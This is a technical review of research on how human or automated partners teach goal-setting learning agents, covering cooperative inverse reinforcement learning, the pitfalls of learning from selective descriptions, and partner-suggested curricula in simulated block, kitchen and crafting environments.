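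The person has a reason to teach, even though the rules don't require it, because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them. Informing the robot is sometimes worth doing her own part less well. In one of the paper's examples, she and the robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

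Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes this is expert behaviour learns only that θ is above one half, so it estimates θ at about 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that θ is close to one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own output but gains 3.2 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that expert behaviour need not be the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects an expert.

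They also show that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, in which the robot's belief about θ summarises everything it has learned. But this solution assumes that the partners can coordinate perfectly before the game begins. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the person might then simply transmit θ through her actions, after which both partners could use ordinary reinforcement learning. That solves the game in theory, but it assumes that the person can already communicate her intentions to the machine, which is the hard part.

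Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the prior agreement with a model of how people choose. The person picks her action with probability

π_H(a_H|s, b_R, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

where b_R is the robot's current belief about θ, Q is the reward the pair can expect from then on, and β measures how reliably she picks good actions. Her choice depends on b_R because what the robot believes affects how it will help. The robot knows this and uses the same formula as the likelihood when it updates its belief.

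Fisac and colleagues tested the approach in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. On her second turn, she waits. Someone who wanted salad and knew that the robot was unsure would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to work out the recipe. The researchers also computed how often the pair would cook the right one of four dishes.

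| How reliably the person picks good actions | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The simulated person in the last column behaves exactly as the robot assumes, so the figures measure the benefit when that assumption is right. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented a faster way to solve such games and compared the two approaches with various numbers of recipes. Cooperative solutions again did better.

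The problem of multiple solutions also arises here. A person and a robot can work together well if pressing a blue button means "fetch the blue object", but they would do equally well if blue meant red and red meant blue, provided both knew it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the equations do not favor it over the other.

### Steering a robot that expects to be taught

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) apply this work to study whether a person can correct a robot that starts with a wrong assumption. Their example has the same structure as the three-block example. The person and the robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs one block on top and one at the side, while shape B needs both at the side. A person who wants A can start with either move, but one who wants B has to start at the side.

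A literal robot assumes that the person picks evenly among the moves that suit her goal. If it gives B a prior probability of b, a block at the side raises that to at most

2b / (1 + b)

however competent it takes her to be. With b = 1/2 this comes to 2/3, which leaves A with the 1/3 found earlier for a teacher who picks at random. When b is below 1/3, the result stays under one half, and the robot goes on to build A. A block on top also leads it to build A. Someone who wants B therefore has no move that will get it.

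A pragmatic robot reasons about a person who considers how a literal robot would respond. She prefers the side if she wants B and the top if she wants A, so as her choices become perfectly reliable, the robot can be certain of her goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal ends up with its own signals and signalling carries no penalty. The person and the robot must both know the set of goals and the prior.

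Some alignment researchers doubt that robots should be pragmatic, since a pragmatic robot's performance may drop more if the person isn't signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, regardless of how accurate its model of her is.

In their own example, suppose one person in five wants B. The literal robot always builds A, which satisfies 80 per cent of people and gives the rest no way to get B. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who knows how it interprets their actions. But if people place their blocks without thinking about the robot, half of those who want A will start at the side and get B, and the success rate falls to 60 per cent. The pragmatic robot is therefore easier to steer than the literal one for people who know how it interprets them, but worse for people who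 don't.

### Goals the teacher has not considered

These models describe how a learner uses a teacher's signal to identify one goal from a set they both already have. The model of Shafto and colleagues requires a list of hypotheses and a prior that teacher and learner share, and they leave new concepts to future work. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning likewise fixes the possible values of the reward parameter θ in advance. Researchers who build Bayesian goal inference into trained robots have kept this assumption. For example, the teacher and learner in the work of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues share goals, states and actions.

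The theory therefore covers only part of what a partner can do to an autotelic agent, and leaves out the new goals that IMAGINE learns from descriptions. In a Bayesian model, a goal missing from the learner's set has zero probability, and no demonstration can raise it. The learner will interpret the demonstration as one of the nearest goal in its set.

Learners in these models also tend to have no goals of their own. In the cooperative game, the robot's only reward is the person's. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) is an exception. Its simulated learners in a navigation task have goals and beliefs that their teacher must take into account, though the learners do not invent those goals. A teacher also has more trouble judging what a self-directed learner has understood. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can infer the robot's belief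 from its behaviour, but an autotelic agent that ignores a demonstration may have misunderstood it, or understood it and be busy with something else.

The most serious failure occurs when the learner has invented a goal that the teacher does not know about. In the three-block example, the learner might have invented goal C, getting the green and red blocks apart, which only demonstration 2 achieves. The teacher still thinks that A and B are the only possible goals, so she uses demonstration 2 to teach A and expects it to identify A unambiguously.

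The learner gives all three goals equal priors and assumes that the teacher knows about all of them. It therefore expects a teacher who meant A to use either demonstration with equal probability, and a teacher who meant C to always use demonstration 2. After seeing demonstration 2, it gives A a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and C a probability of 2/3. Further rounds of reasoning leave these numbers unchanged. The teacher chose demonstration 2 to leave no doubt that the goal was A, but the learner considers C twice as likely.

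If the teacher repeats the demonstration and the learner treats each repetition as an independent choice, the probability the learner assigns to A falls to 1/5 after two showings and 1/9 after three. Giving demonstration 1 and then demonstration 2 would identify A for certain, since only A fits both, but the teacher has no reason to do this because she does not know that C exists.

Teaching can also suffer when teacher and learner perceive things differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that such differences harm teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, though demonstrations are less likely to convey fine distinctions. A teacher can also misjudge the learner without overlooking a goal. In the model from *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020), the learner starts with a score for every hypothesis and follows a rule to change the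 scores after each example. A teacher could be wrong about the starting scores or the rule.

A learner could guard against some of these errors by treating an action that fits none of its goals as a warning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically respond to such an action by losing confidence and doing nothing. But demonstration 2 fits C perfectly, so the learner with the invented goal would get no warning. The teacher might not get one either. If the learner copies demonstration 2 in pursuit of C, she sees the blue block next to the green one and can reasonably conclude that the lesson worked. The mistake would become visible only in a different scene, such as one with the three blocks scattered across the table. Green and red would already be apart, so the learner would count the goal as achieved without moving anything.

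## Simulations in which the partner describes what happened

The Bayesian models of teaching assume that teacher and learner already share a list of goals. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, a learner that starts with an empty list. It adds goals from the descriptions given by its partner, who gives no commands or rewards.

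### How IMAGINE learns from descriptions

IMAGINE controls a hand in a flat simulated world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types, including animals, plants, furniture, food and water. The hand can move around, pick things up and make living things grow. Animals grow when the hand brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The partner is a short program that stands in for a parent and produces sentences from templates.

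An episode has six steps:

1. The agent picks a sentence from its list of goals, such as "grow red cat", and passes it to the partner. Before it has any goals, it pursues a random string of numbers.
2. The partner arranges the scene so that the goal is possible, here with a red cat, some food or water and one random object.
3. The agent acts until the episode ends.
4. The partner checks the final scene and gives every sentence in its repertoire that is true of it.
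5. The agent adds any new sentences to its known goals. It stores the scene as an example of success for each sentence it received, and as an example of failure for every known goal the partner did not mention.
6. Every 1,200 episodes, the agent retrains a classifier on these examples. Given a scene and a goal sentence, the classifier answers yes or no, and this answer is the agent's reward.

The classifier is therefore the agent's success function, and it is learned only from the words the partner chooses. The agent also uses the classifier for hindsight relabelling. For each stored step, it checks up to 40 other goals to find one that the scene satisfies.

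Counting silence as failure in step 5 is safe only because this partner mentions everything the agent achieves, such as grasping a red rose.

### Goals the partner never described

The agent can achieve 256 goals in Playground. Colas and colleagues had the partner keep quiet about 64 of them, even when the agent achieved one, to test the agent on goals it had never heard described. The trained agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time on the goals the partner did describe.

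IMAGINE invents new goals by swapping words in known ones. Given "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". This produces 136 new sentences, 56 of which are among the 64 held-back goals. The others are meaningless ("go bottom top") or impossible ("grow red lamp"). Agents that practised imagined goals succeeded on 76% of their attempts at held-back goals, compared with 51% for agents that did not.

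Random sentences made from the same words brought no such gain, so the gain did not come merely from training on more sentences. The gain also depended on a network that processes each object separately, which makes it easy to transfer a skill from one object to another. With a policy network that processed the whole scene at once, success was 0.15 with imagination and 0.17 without.

Growing plants best shows how far the agent's standard of success can extend beyond the partner's descriptions. The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it had imagined goals such as "grow green tree" and begun to practise them, it shifted towards water. The classifier had learned from animals to detect growth as a change in size, and only water makes a plant bigger, so the agent was rewarding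 itself correctly.

Such extensions are less reliable than what the partner teaches directly. Colas and colleagues scored the classifier on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed successes and false ones. It scored 0.98 on described goals and 0.64 on held-back ones. It did badly on goals containing the word "flower", which the partner never used. The agent also tried to grow furniture, which is impossible in Playground. To avoid such wasted practice, Colas and colleagues suggested choosing imagined goals by learning progress. Gaven and colleagues have since built such a selector for a language-model agent. It predicts the agent's progress on a goal from the agent's experience with similar goals it has practised. A person may also later need to steer the agent away from goals it has invented.

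The agent did not need constant descriptions. When the partner was present in a random 10 per cent of episodes, agents with imagination did as well on held-back goals as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. They did better than this baseline when the same amount of feedback came in the first 10 per cent of episodes. In another set of runs, they matched the baseline when the partner gave only one true description and one explicitly false one per episode. With five runs per condition, small differences would be hard to detect. In these experiments, the partner never chose what to leave out in order to teach.

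### What selective description does to the success function

Suppose the partner mentions a grasped red rose with probability q and never mentions one that the agent has not grasped. A classifier trained on these mentions estimates

P(mentioned|s) = q · P(achieved|s)

If the scene shows clearly whether the agent is holding a red rose, the classifier's best estimate is zero for a failure. For a success, it is q, the probability that the partner mentions the success. IMAGINE's classifier answers yes when its estimate is above 0.5, so if q is below 0.5, it calls real successes failures. For example, if the agent grasps a red rose in 100 episodes and the partner mentions it in 40, the classifier gets 40 positive and 60 negative examples of essentially the same scene. Its best estimate is 0.4, so it rejects all 100 successes, including the 40 that the partner described.

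This is a known problem in positive-unlabelled learning, which is machine learning from data in which only some of the positive examples have labels. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) gives the general result that a classifier that treats every unlabelled example as negative learns how likely an example is to have a label instead of how likely it is to be positive.

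One detail of IMAGINE's training changes the threshold. The agent builds its training batches so that 20 per cent of the examples for each goal are positive. Suppose it achieves a goal in a share p of its stored episodes. Mentioned successes then make up 0.2 of the examples for that goal, and unmentioned successes make up 0.8·p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The classifier accepts a success if the mentioned ones outweigh the unmentioned ones, which requires

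q > (4p − 1)/(3p)

| Share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal | How often the partner must mention it |
|---|---|
| 10% | Any rate above zero |
| 25% | Any rate above zero |
| 40% | More than 50% |
| 60% | More than 78% |
| 90% | More than 96% |

Rebalancing protects rare goals when the partner leaves successes unmentioned. With three objects in a scene, the agent will seldom end up holding a red rose, so the partner could often fail to mention this success without misleading the agent. Broad goals such as "grasp any red thing" are more vulnerable to omissions, and the risk grows as the agent improves. If the partner mentions 40 per cent of successes, the agent recognises its successes until it achieves the goal in about 36 per cent of episodes. Above that rate, it begins to count them as failures.

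A deliberate teacher could easily cause this. Good tutors comment on what is new and stop remarking on what the learner now does easily, so q falls for the goals that the agent achieves most often. Naming a goal once and then never mentioning it again could be worse than never naming it, because IMAGINE counts silence as failure only for goals it has received from the partner. The partner's silence about growing plants therefore did no harm. If the partner had said "you grew a green tree" once, IMAGINE would have counted every later success that the partner didn't mention as a failure.

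The partner may also mention a goal only when the agent achieves it in a certain way. If the partner comments on large red roses but never on small ones, the classifier can learn to accept only large ones. It then predicts what the partner would mention rather than whether the agent achieved the goal. Rebalancing would not help, because the small roses never appear among the positive examples.

Sometimes the partner wants this. A partner who says "you tidied the kitchen" only when every surface is clear is setting a standard by staying silent the rest of the time. But a partner who has grown bored of commenting on tidy kitchens produces the same data, so the classifier can't distinguish the two.

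### Learning from an incomplete description

The simplest remedy is for the partner to point out failures too, so that the agent can ignore goals the partner has not mentioned. A scene with a grasped red rose is then sometimes labeled a success and never a failure, so the classifier should accept it however small q is. IMAGINE's runs with one true and one false description per episode suggest that a little of this feedback can be enough. The partner still has to choose which failures to point out. If it never says that a pink rose is not a red one, the agent may not learn the boundary between red and pink.

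Alternatively, the agent can correct for the missing mentions by dividing the classifier's estimate by q, provided it knows q and the partner mentions every kind of success equally often. With q = 0.4, any estimate above 0.2 would then count as a success. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) attributes the assumption of a constant q to work by Elkan and Noto in 2008.

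*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied a related correction to robots. A common way to learn a reward function from demonstrations is to train a classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from the robot's. This treats everything the robot does as failure, which becomes less accurate as the robot improves. Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Their approach outperformed a strong version of the standard method by a large margin, but it needs an estimate of how much of the robot's behaviour is successful.

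A teacher who chooses what to mention breaks the assumption that q is constant. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) replaces it with a propensity score, which is each example's own probability of receiving a label. For an agent with a partner, this amounts to modelling why the partner speaks. If the agent puts the probability that it has achieved a goal at π before the partner responds, then after silence it should put it at

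P(achieved|silence) = (1 − q)π / ((1 − q)π + 1 − π)

When π = 0.5, silence lowers the probability to 0.05 if the partner nearly always mentions this achievement (q = 0.95), but only to 0.49 if the partner has long since stopped mentioning it (q = 0.05). A pragmatic learner would reason this way, much as preschoolers did when they inferred less from a teacher's silence after an interrupted lesson.

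It is hard to estimate q, the probability that the partner mentions an outcome when it occurs, because an outcome that is common but seldom mentioned can produce the same number of mentions as one that is rare but always mentioned. Methods for estimating q usually assume that some examples are certain to be positive. An autotelic agent could create such examples by reproducing a scene that its partner has already described, then counting how often the partner describes it again. But this would underestimate q for new achievements if the partner tires of repeating itself.

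### Descriptions when success is already fixed

DECSTR, the block-stacking agent, avoids the problem because descriptions do not alter its built-in success function. After DECSTR has learned to arrange the blocks, the partner comments on 5,000 of its attempts. Each comment describes one change, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". Akakzia and colleagues use these examples to train a generator that takes a sentence and the current scene and proposes configurations to aim for.

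The partner's descriptions are far from complete. On average, a sentence and a starting scene are compatible with 16.7 final configurations, of which the training data contain only 3.4. The generator has to infer the rest, and if it misses one, the agent won't choose that configuration when it receives the sentence. The agent can still reach the configuration as a goal of its own and recognise that it has done so. The same design also means that no sentence could give DECSTR a new kind of goal, such as one about colour or tidiness.

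### Absorbing a culture's goals

Sigaud and colleagues call DECSTR a Vygotskian agent because it connects a tutor's words to its own experience. Colas and colleagues make a fuller Vygotskian proposal in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, arguing that agents should acquire many of their goals from human culture, chiefly through language.

Agents that learn alone tend to pursue goals that are concrete, such as making the camera image match a target, and close to what they have already experienced. People pursue far more varied and abstract goals, and learn many of them from others. Language makes this possible. A word such as "red" groups things that look different, grammar lets speakers describe events that have never happened, and stories and instructions pass on what earlier generations found worth doing.

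Colas and colleagues say that an agent should both use the language it receives to reorganize how it represents the world and internalize its partner's guidance by learning to produce similar language. IMAGINE does a little of both. Its classifier learns to predict what the partner would say about a scene, and it swaps words to produce new sentences like the partner's. An agent that internalizes a partner this way will also learn to leave out what the partner habitually leaves out, unless it has some way to correct for this.

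The proposal relies on the claim that people need language to develop some of their higher mental abilities. Philosophers and psychologists dispute how far this is true, and animals and infants manage complex thought without language. This dispute does not affect the more modest claim that an agent is unlikely to find goals people care about without some contact with people. Colas and colleagues also expect such agents to be better aligned with human values and norms. But an agent that absorbs a culture's goals will absorb the bad ones along with the good, and it may learn what people value without acting on those values.

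### A language model as the partner

IMAGINE took tens of thousands of episodes to train, too many for a person to describe. In LMA3, Colas and colleagues used the early 2023 version of ChatGPT as a rough model of human culture. The agent acts through typed commands in a simulated kitchen. After each episode, the language model reads a record of what happened and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved. In a separate query, it judges whether the agent really achieved each one. The agent then stores the shortest series of actions known to achieve each goal.

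In 10,000 episodes, the agents collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions, from "slice a yellow potato" to "waste food". When the researchers replaced simple examples in their instructions to the language model with ones such as "open three containers", the agents collected more varied and abstract goals.

Selective description also occurred in LMA3. The researchers wrote their own list of 69 goals for testing, then searched the agents' stored actions with a perfect detector for these goals. The agents had achieved about 98 per cent of them, but the language model had sometimes described something else instead. The researchers had told it to describe the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals, so it may have left out goals such as opening a fridge.

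Omissions like these would have become examples of failure in IMAGINE, but in LMA3 they only kept a goal off the agent's list, because the agent learned nothing from what a description left out and relied on the separate query to judge success. Compared with human judgements of 100 episodes, the language model missed 9 per cent of successes and accepted 9 per cent of failures. Since the agent keeps only the shortest series of actions for each goal, a short one that the model wrongly accepted could replace a longer one that worked. LMA3 also started every episode in an identical kitchen and replayed stored actions, so unlike IMAGINE, it did not test whether the skills would work elsewhere.

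Using a language model in this way assumes that its judgments of what is interesting match people's. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested a related assumption with a game in which players choose which of six potions to learn to brew. They compared five language models with 175 people. People tended to explore and gradually learn several recipes, and they differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either kept returning to a recipe they had solved or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people but still varied less than they did. Asking models to act as human participants helped little. The game tested how models choose goals, not how they describe events, but the results give reason to doubt that one model can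 represent the range of interests in a culture.

### From kitchens to robots and websites

Two studies from 2026 use a model's descriptions to make failed attempts at tasks set by people useful for training. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to put a green container in a bowl. The robot often picked up a roll of tape instead. A video-interpreting model described what the robot had done, for example "move the tape to the bowl", then judged every attempt in the batch against that description. After 160 attempts, the robot succeeded 56 per cent of the time, up from zero. The same training method without the descriptions reached 22 per cent.

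The researchers allowed the model to answer that nothing worth describing had happened, or that it was unsure whether an attempt had succeeded. Removing either option slowed learning in simulation. The descriptions also had to fit the behaviour. When the researchers shuffled them among batches of attempts, success at closing a simulated microwave fell from 94 per cent to zero.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies a similar method to language models that carry out tasks on websites and with other software. One model reads a failed attempt and writes a request that the attempt would have satisfied, and a model from a different developer has to confirm that the two match. This check and a filter for badly flawed attempts together cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. Models trained on both successes and relabelled failures did 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points better on new tasks than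 models trained on successes alone.

Both systems check a description before training on it, and neither treats a goal as failed just because the describing model didn't mention it. They show that descriptions can make practice more productive outside a toy world. But their learners work on tasks that people assign, so the evidence on how a partner's descriptions affect the goals an agent sets for itself still comes mainly from Playground and the simulated kitchen.

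## Simulations in which the partner suggests goals

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia and colleagues let the partner propose a goal before an episode. The goal can be an arrangement of blocks that the agent has never produced. By contrast, a partner who only describes must wait until the agent has done something worth describing.

Their agent, GANGSTR, controls a simulated robot arm with five blocks in front of it and represents the scene with the same kinds of yes-or-no facts as DECSTR. Five blocks make ten pairs, which gives 30 facts and over a billion combinations, of which only about 70,000 are physically reachable. Every episode starts with all the blocks unstacked on the table, so this partner, unlike DECSTR's, can't help by setting out a half-built tower.

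### How the partner chooses a suggestion

The partner is a program with a map and a list. The map contains every configuration the blocks can form, and it links two configurations when moving one block turns one into the other. The researchers generated the map with a program that moves blocks around a grid. The list records every configuration the agent has discovered so far. The partner compares the two to find stepping stones, which are known configurations one move away from an unknown one.

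The agent begins with random actions and finds some easy configurations. From then on, a fixed share of its episodes are social:

1. The partner proposes a stepping stone, called the frontier goal.
2. If the agent reaches it, the partner proposes an unknown configuration one block-move further on, called the beyond goal.
3. If the agent fails at the beyond goal, it stores the pair.

In half of its solo episodes, the agent picks a configuration at random from those it has discovered, each with equal probability. In the other half, it takes a stored pair of goals and attempts them in order, as if the partner were there.

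GANGSTR also builds its own map of the configurations it has discovered. For each link between them, it keeps a running estimate of how often it succeeds at that move, and it multiplies the estimates along a route to get the chance of completing it. Three moves that each work 90 per cent of the time have a 73 per cent chance of success overall, compared with 64 per cent for two moves that each work 80 per cent of the time. In tests, the agent takes the route most likely to succeed. An agent without this map did more than 45 per cent worse, even with the partner's help.

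### From a stack of four to a stack of five

Suppose GANGSTR has built a stack of four blocks and the fifth lies apart. It has never seen a stack of five, so it cannot choose one as a goal. It could produce one only by accident, if it dropped the last block on top while pursuing another goal.

It would rarely even be in a position to have that accident. About 70,000 configurations are reachable, and 120 of them contain a stack of four of the five blocks. An agent that knew every configuration and chose each with equal probability would aim for one of these stacks about once in 580 episodes.

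The partner finds the stack of four on its list and, next to it on the map, a stack of five that is not on the list. It proposes the stack of four, which the agent builds block by block, and then the stack of five. If the arm knocks the tower over after lifting the last block, the agent earns no reward but stores the two goals as a pair. In later solo episodes, it rebuilds the stack of four and tries for five again. Once an attempt works, the agent can choose the stack of five as a goal for itself and has a successful attempt to learn from.

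In the learning curves for stacks of four and five, the partner's proposals came first, then the first chance successes, then more frequent ones, and finally reliable success when the agent aimed for the stack.

The agent discovered two other structures without help: two separate stacks of two, and a small pyramid beside a stack of two. But it could not reproduce them reliably until the partner began suggesting them. The suggestions therefore helped with practice as well as discovery, probably because the stepping stone gave the agent an easier starting point.

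### How much help the agent needed

The researchers trained five agents per condition and tested them on 11 classes of configuration that people can easily describe, such as a stack of a given height. They drew 24 goals from each class and averaged the 11 success rates. Every agent with a partner beat the agents without one by more than 30 per cent.

| Share of social episodes | Result |
|---|---|
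| None | Fails to master tall stacks and combined structures |
| 0.1% | Begins to master some of them |
| 0.2% | Discovers and masters every class |
| 5% or 20% | Masters them faster than at 100% |
| 100% | Learns more slowly than at 5% or 20% |

Akakzia and colleagues' tests can't establish their conclusion that 0.2 per cent is enough for the agent to master every possible configuration. The 11 classes tested contain at most 120 configurations each, so together they cover at most 1,320, or under 2 per cent of what the agent can reach.

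Sigaud and colleagues compare the advantage of having the partner present in a moderate share of episodes to the finding that guided play works better than free play or direct instruction. The comparison is loose, because the agents at 5, 20 and 100 per cent differed in how fast they learned, and the partner followed the same routine each time, so the 100 per cent condition was not direct instruction in the classroom sense. An agent whose partner is always present also has no solo episodes in which to rehearse, which may be why it learned more slowly.

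Rehearsal mattered most when the partner was rarely present. When the partner appeared in 0.2 per cent of episodes, agents that could not store failed pairs struggled. At 20 per cent, they eventually did as well as the others but took longer. As long as an agent has failed pairs in memory, it spends half of its solo episodes rehearsing them, so even a partner who appears in 0.2 per cent of episodes can determine what the agent practises in about half of them.

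The partner eventually runs out of goals to suggest, because every neighbour of a known configuration is also known. When 20 per cent of episodes were social, this happened about 30 per cent of the way through training, and the agent practised alone from then on. Without rehearsal, it happened later.

### Why the agent's own curriculum fell short

Akakzia and colleagues tried two automatic curricula, which are rules by which an agent uses its own record to decide what to practise. If such a rule worked as well as the partner, there would be little reason to have a partner.

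The first method sorted discovered goals into 11 buckets, one for each test class, and favoured the buckets in which the agent was making most progress. It did better than choosing evenly among known goals, but the agent did not master all the classes, even though the researchers had given the method the classes used in the test. The second method trained three networks to estimate the value of each goal and favoured the goals whose estimates were most uncertain. It did no better than choosing evenly.

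Under both rules, the agent chooses only among goals it has already discovered, so it cannot pick the stack of five. A rule based on learning progress also tends to neglect the stepping stone, the stack of four, which the agent needs to reach to find the stack of five. Under DECSTR's rule, for example, the stack of four has a weight of zero if the agent always succeeds at it.

The comparison favours the partner, which had a complete map while the curricula had none. A fairer comparison would use an agent that returns to the edge of what it has discovered and explores from there. The Go-Explore algorithm does this, and Akakzia and colleagues describe it as close to their own approach, but neither of their curricula works that way. An agent could also invent unknown configurations by changing some of the 30 facts. But without a map it would have trouble identifying the possible ones, since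 only about one combination in 15,000 is possible.

### Predicting progress across many goals

Learning progress is also hard to measure when there are many goals. An agent with 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes can try each goal only 20 times on average, which is too few to track a changing success rate. MAGELLAN, the selector that Gaven and colleagues built for a language-model agent, deals with this by sharing evidence between goals with similar meanings.

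The language model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it estimates the agent's chance of success. The researchers train both on the results of recent episodes. They also keep older copies of the estimator, and the predicted learning progress on goal g is the difference between the new and old estimates:

|C_now(g) − C_then(g)|

If the agent gets better at growing one plant, its estimates for similar plants rise too, including plants it has never tried to grow. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100 to 20 per cent during training, and picks the rest in proportion to predicted progress.

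The researchers tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-only environment related to IMAGINE's Playground. Each of its 25,000 goals combines an instruction with a set of available objects. In 80 per cent of the goals, the instruction can't be carried out with those objects, and another 16 per cent only require the agent to grasp something. The hardest task, growing a carnivore, makes up about 25 goals, or 0.1 per cent.

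Across eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90 per cent success in every category. On goals outside the training set, its estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

A method that used groups of goals defined by experts learned faster still. It explored by picking one of five groups at random, and one group held all the impossible goals. It therefore tried growing a carnivore in about one random choice in five, compared with one in a thousand for MAGELLAN. When the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, MAGELLAN carried over any progress the agent was already making on growing carnivores. But if the agent wasn't making progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no advantage, and the method with expert groups again found something learnable sooner.

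People seem to choose what to learn in a similar way. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who were free to pick their own tasks chose them using their sense of their own progress.

MAGELLAN weakens the case for having a partner choose among goals the agent already has. It is less relevant to a partner like the one in *Help Me Explore*, because Little-Zoo gives the agent all its goals and a success function at the start. The expert groups, which are in effect a person's advice about which goals belong together, also still improved on what the agent could work out alone.

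### Getting the map from a language model

Past progress gives no reason to prefer one goal over another if the agent has not yet succeeded at either. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, fill this gap with a language model's general knowledge. Before training, the model reads descriptions of the goals and the learner and judges which goals would help with which others. The curriculum then scores each goal m as

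S(m) = |LP(m)|^ρ · (w(m) + α·D(m))

Here w(m) is how much the designers care about the goal, D(m) is how much learning the goal should help the agent with other goals that matter, α sets the balance between the two, and ρ controls how strongly the curriculum favours fast progress. For goals the agent cannot yet achieve, a second score replaces progress with an estimate of how ready the agent is to learn them. That estimate rises as the agent masters goals that the language model listed as signs of readiness.

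The researchers tested this in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, with 256 goals written as text. In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted. The table gives average success over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Practising only the target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
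| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

For the wood target, the curriculum first favoured smaller amounts of wood and moved to 64 as the agent mastered those. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the language model's judgements mainly sped up learning.

The learning-progress method was at a disadvantage in these experiments because only the target counted, so it gave all other goals the same weight, however fast the agent was improving at those goals. When all 256 goals counted equally, the language model's judgements sped up early learning, but both methods ended at about the same level. The gain lasted only when the agent could reuse a skill learned for one goal as a step towards another. That agent finished at 31.3 per cent with the language model's judgements and 25.5 per cent with learning progress.

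So the knowledge of which goals lead to others doesn't have to come from a person or a hand-built map, and it doesn't have to be exact. When Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the goal labels on the language model's chart of which goals help with others, some of the benefit remained, partly because some shuffled charts still happened to favour a real prerequisite. But their goal list was fixed, and they consulted the language model only before training. The partner in *Help Me Explore*, by contrast, updates its list of the agent's discoveries throughout training and can propose goals the agent has never encountered.

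### What a suggestion changes

A suggestion changes which goals GANGSTR practises and how often, but not its success function. The designers wrote that function, so the agent can recognise a stack of five the first time it builds one. A bad suggestion therefore wastes practice but cannot teach the agent to reward itself for the wrong thing, whereas a bad description could teach IMAGINE to do so. As with DECSTR, the partner cannot introduce a kind of goal that the built-in facts do not express.

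The protocol requires a partner with a list of the possible configurations. A program can generate this list for five blocks, but nobody has one for a kitchen. The partner also has an exact record of which configurations the agent has found, which a person would have to work out by watching. It passes goals directly to the agent in the agent's own format, so there is no language to misunderstand.

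GANGSTR pursues every suggestion immediately, so the experiments also don't test how an agent would weigh a suggestion against a goal of its own. Learning progress would be a poor basis for that decision. DECSTR's rule would give no weight to a mastered frontier goal, or to the beyond goal, because the agent has never made progress on it. An agent using this rule would therefore reject the pair of suggestions that leads to the stack of five.

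### Learners that decide when and whom to ask

Some earlier robots combined their own motives with a person's suggestions. Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) gave a robot called Leo drives for novelty and mastery, which determined whether it learned a new task, practised an old one or explored. A person could also point out an event or suggest an action for Leo to try.

Akakzia and colleagues propose that future versions of their agent should ask for help when they need it. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018; first published in 2012) had already presented an algorithm that does this. It is a version of socially guided intrinsic motivation, in which a robot combines exploration driven by its own learning progress with help from teachers. In this version, the learner decides what to practise, whether to ask for help and which teacher to ask.

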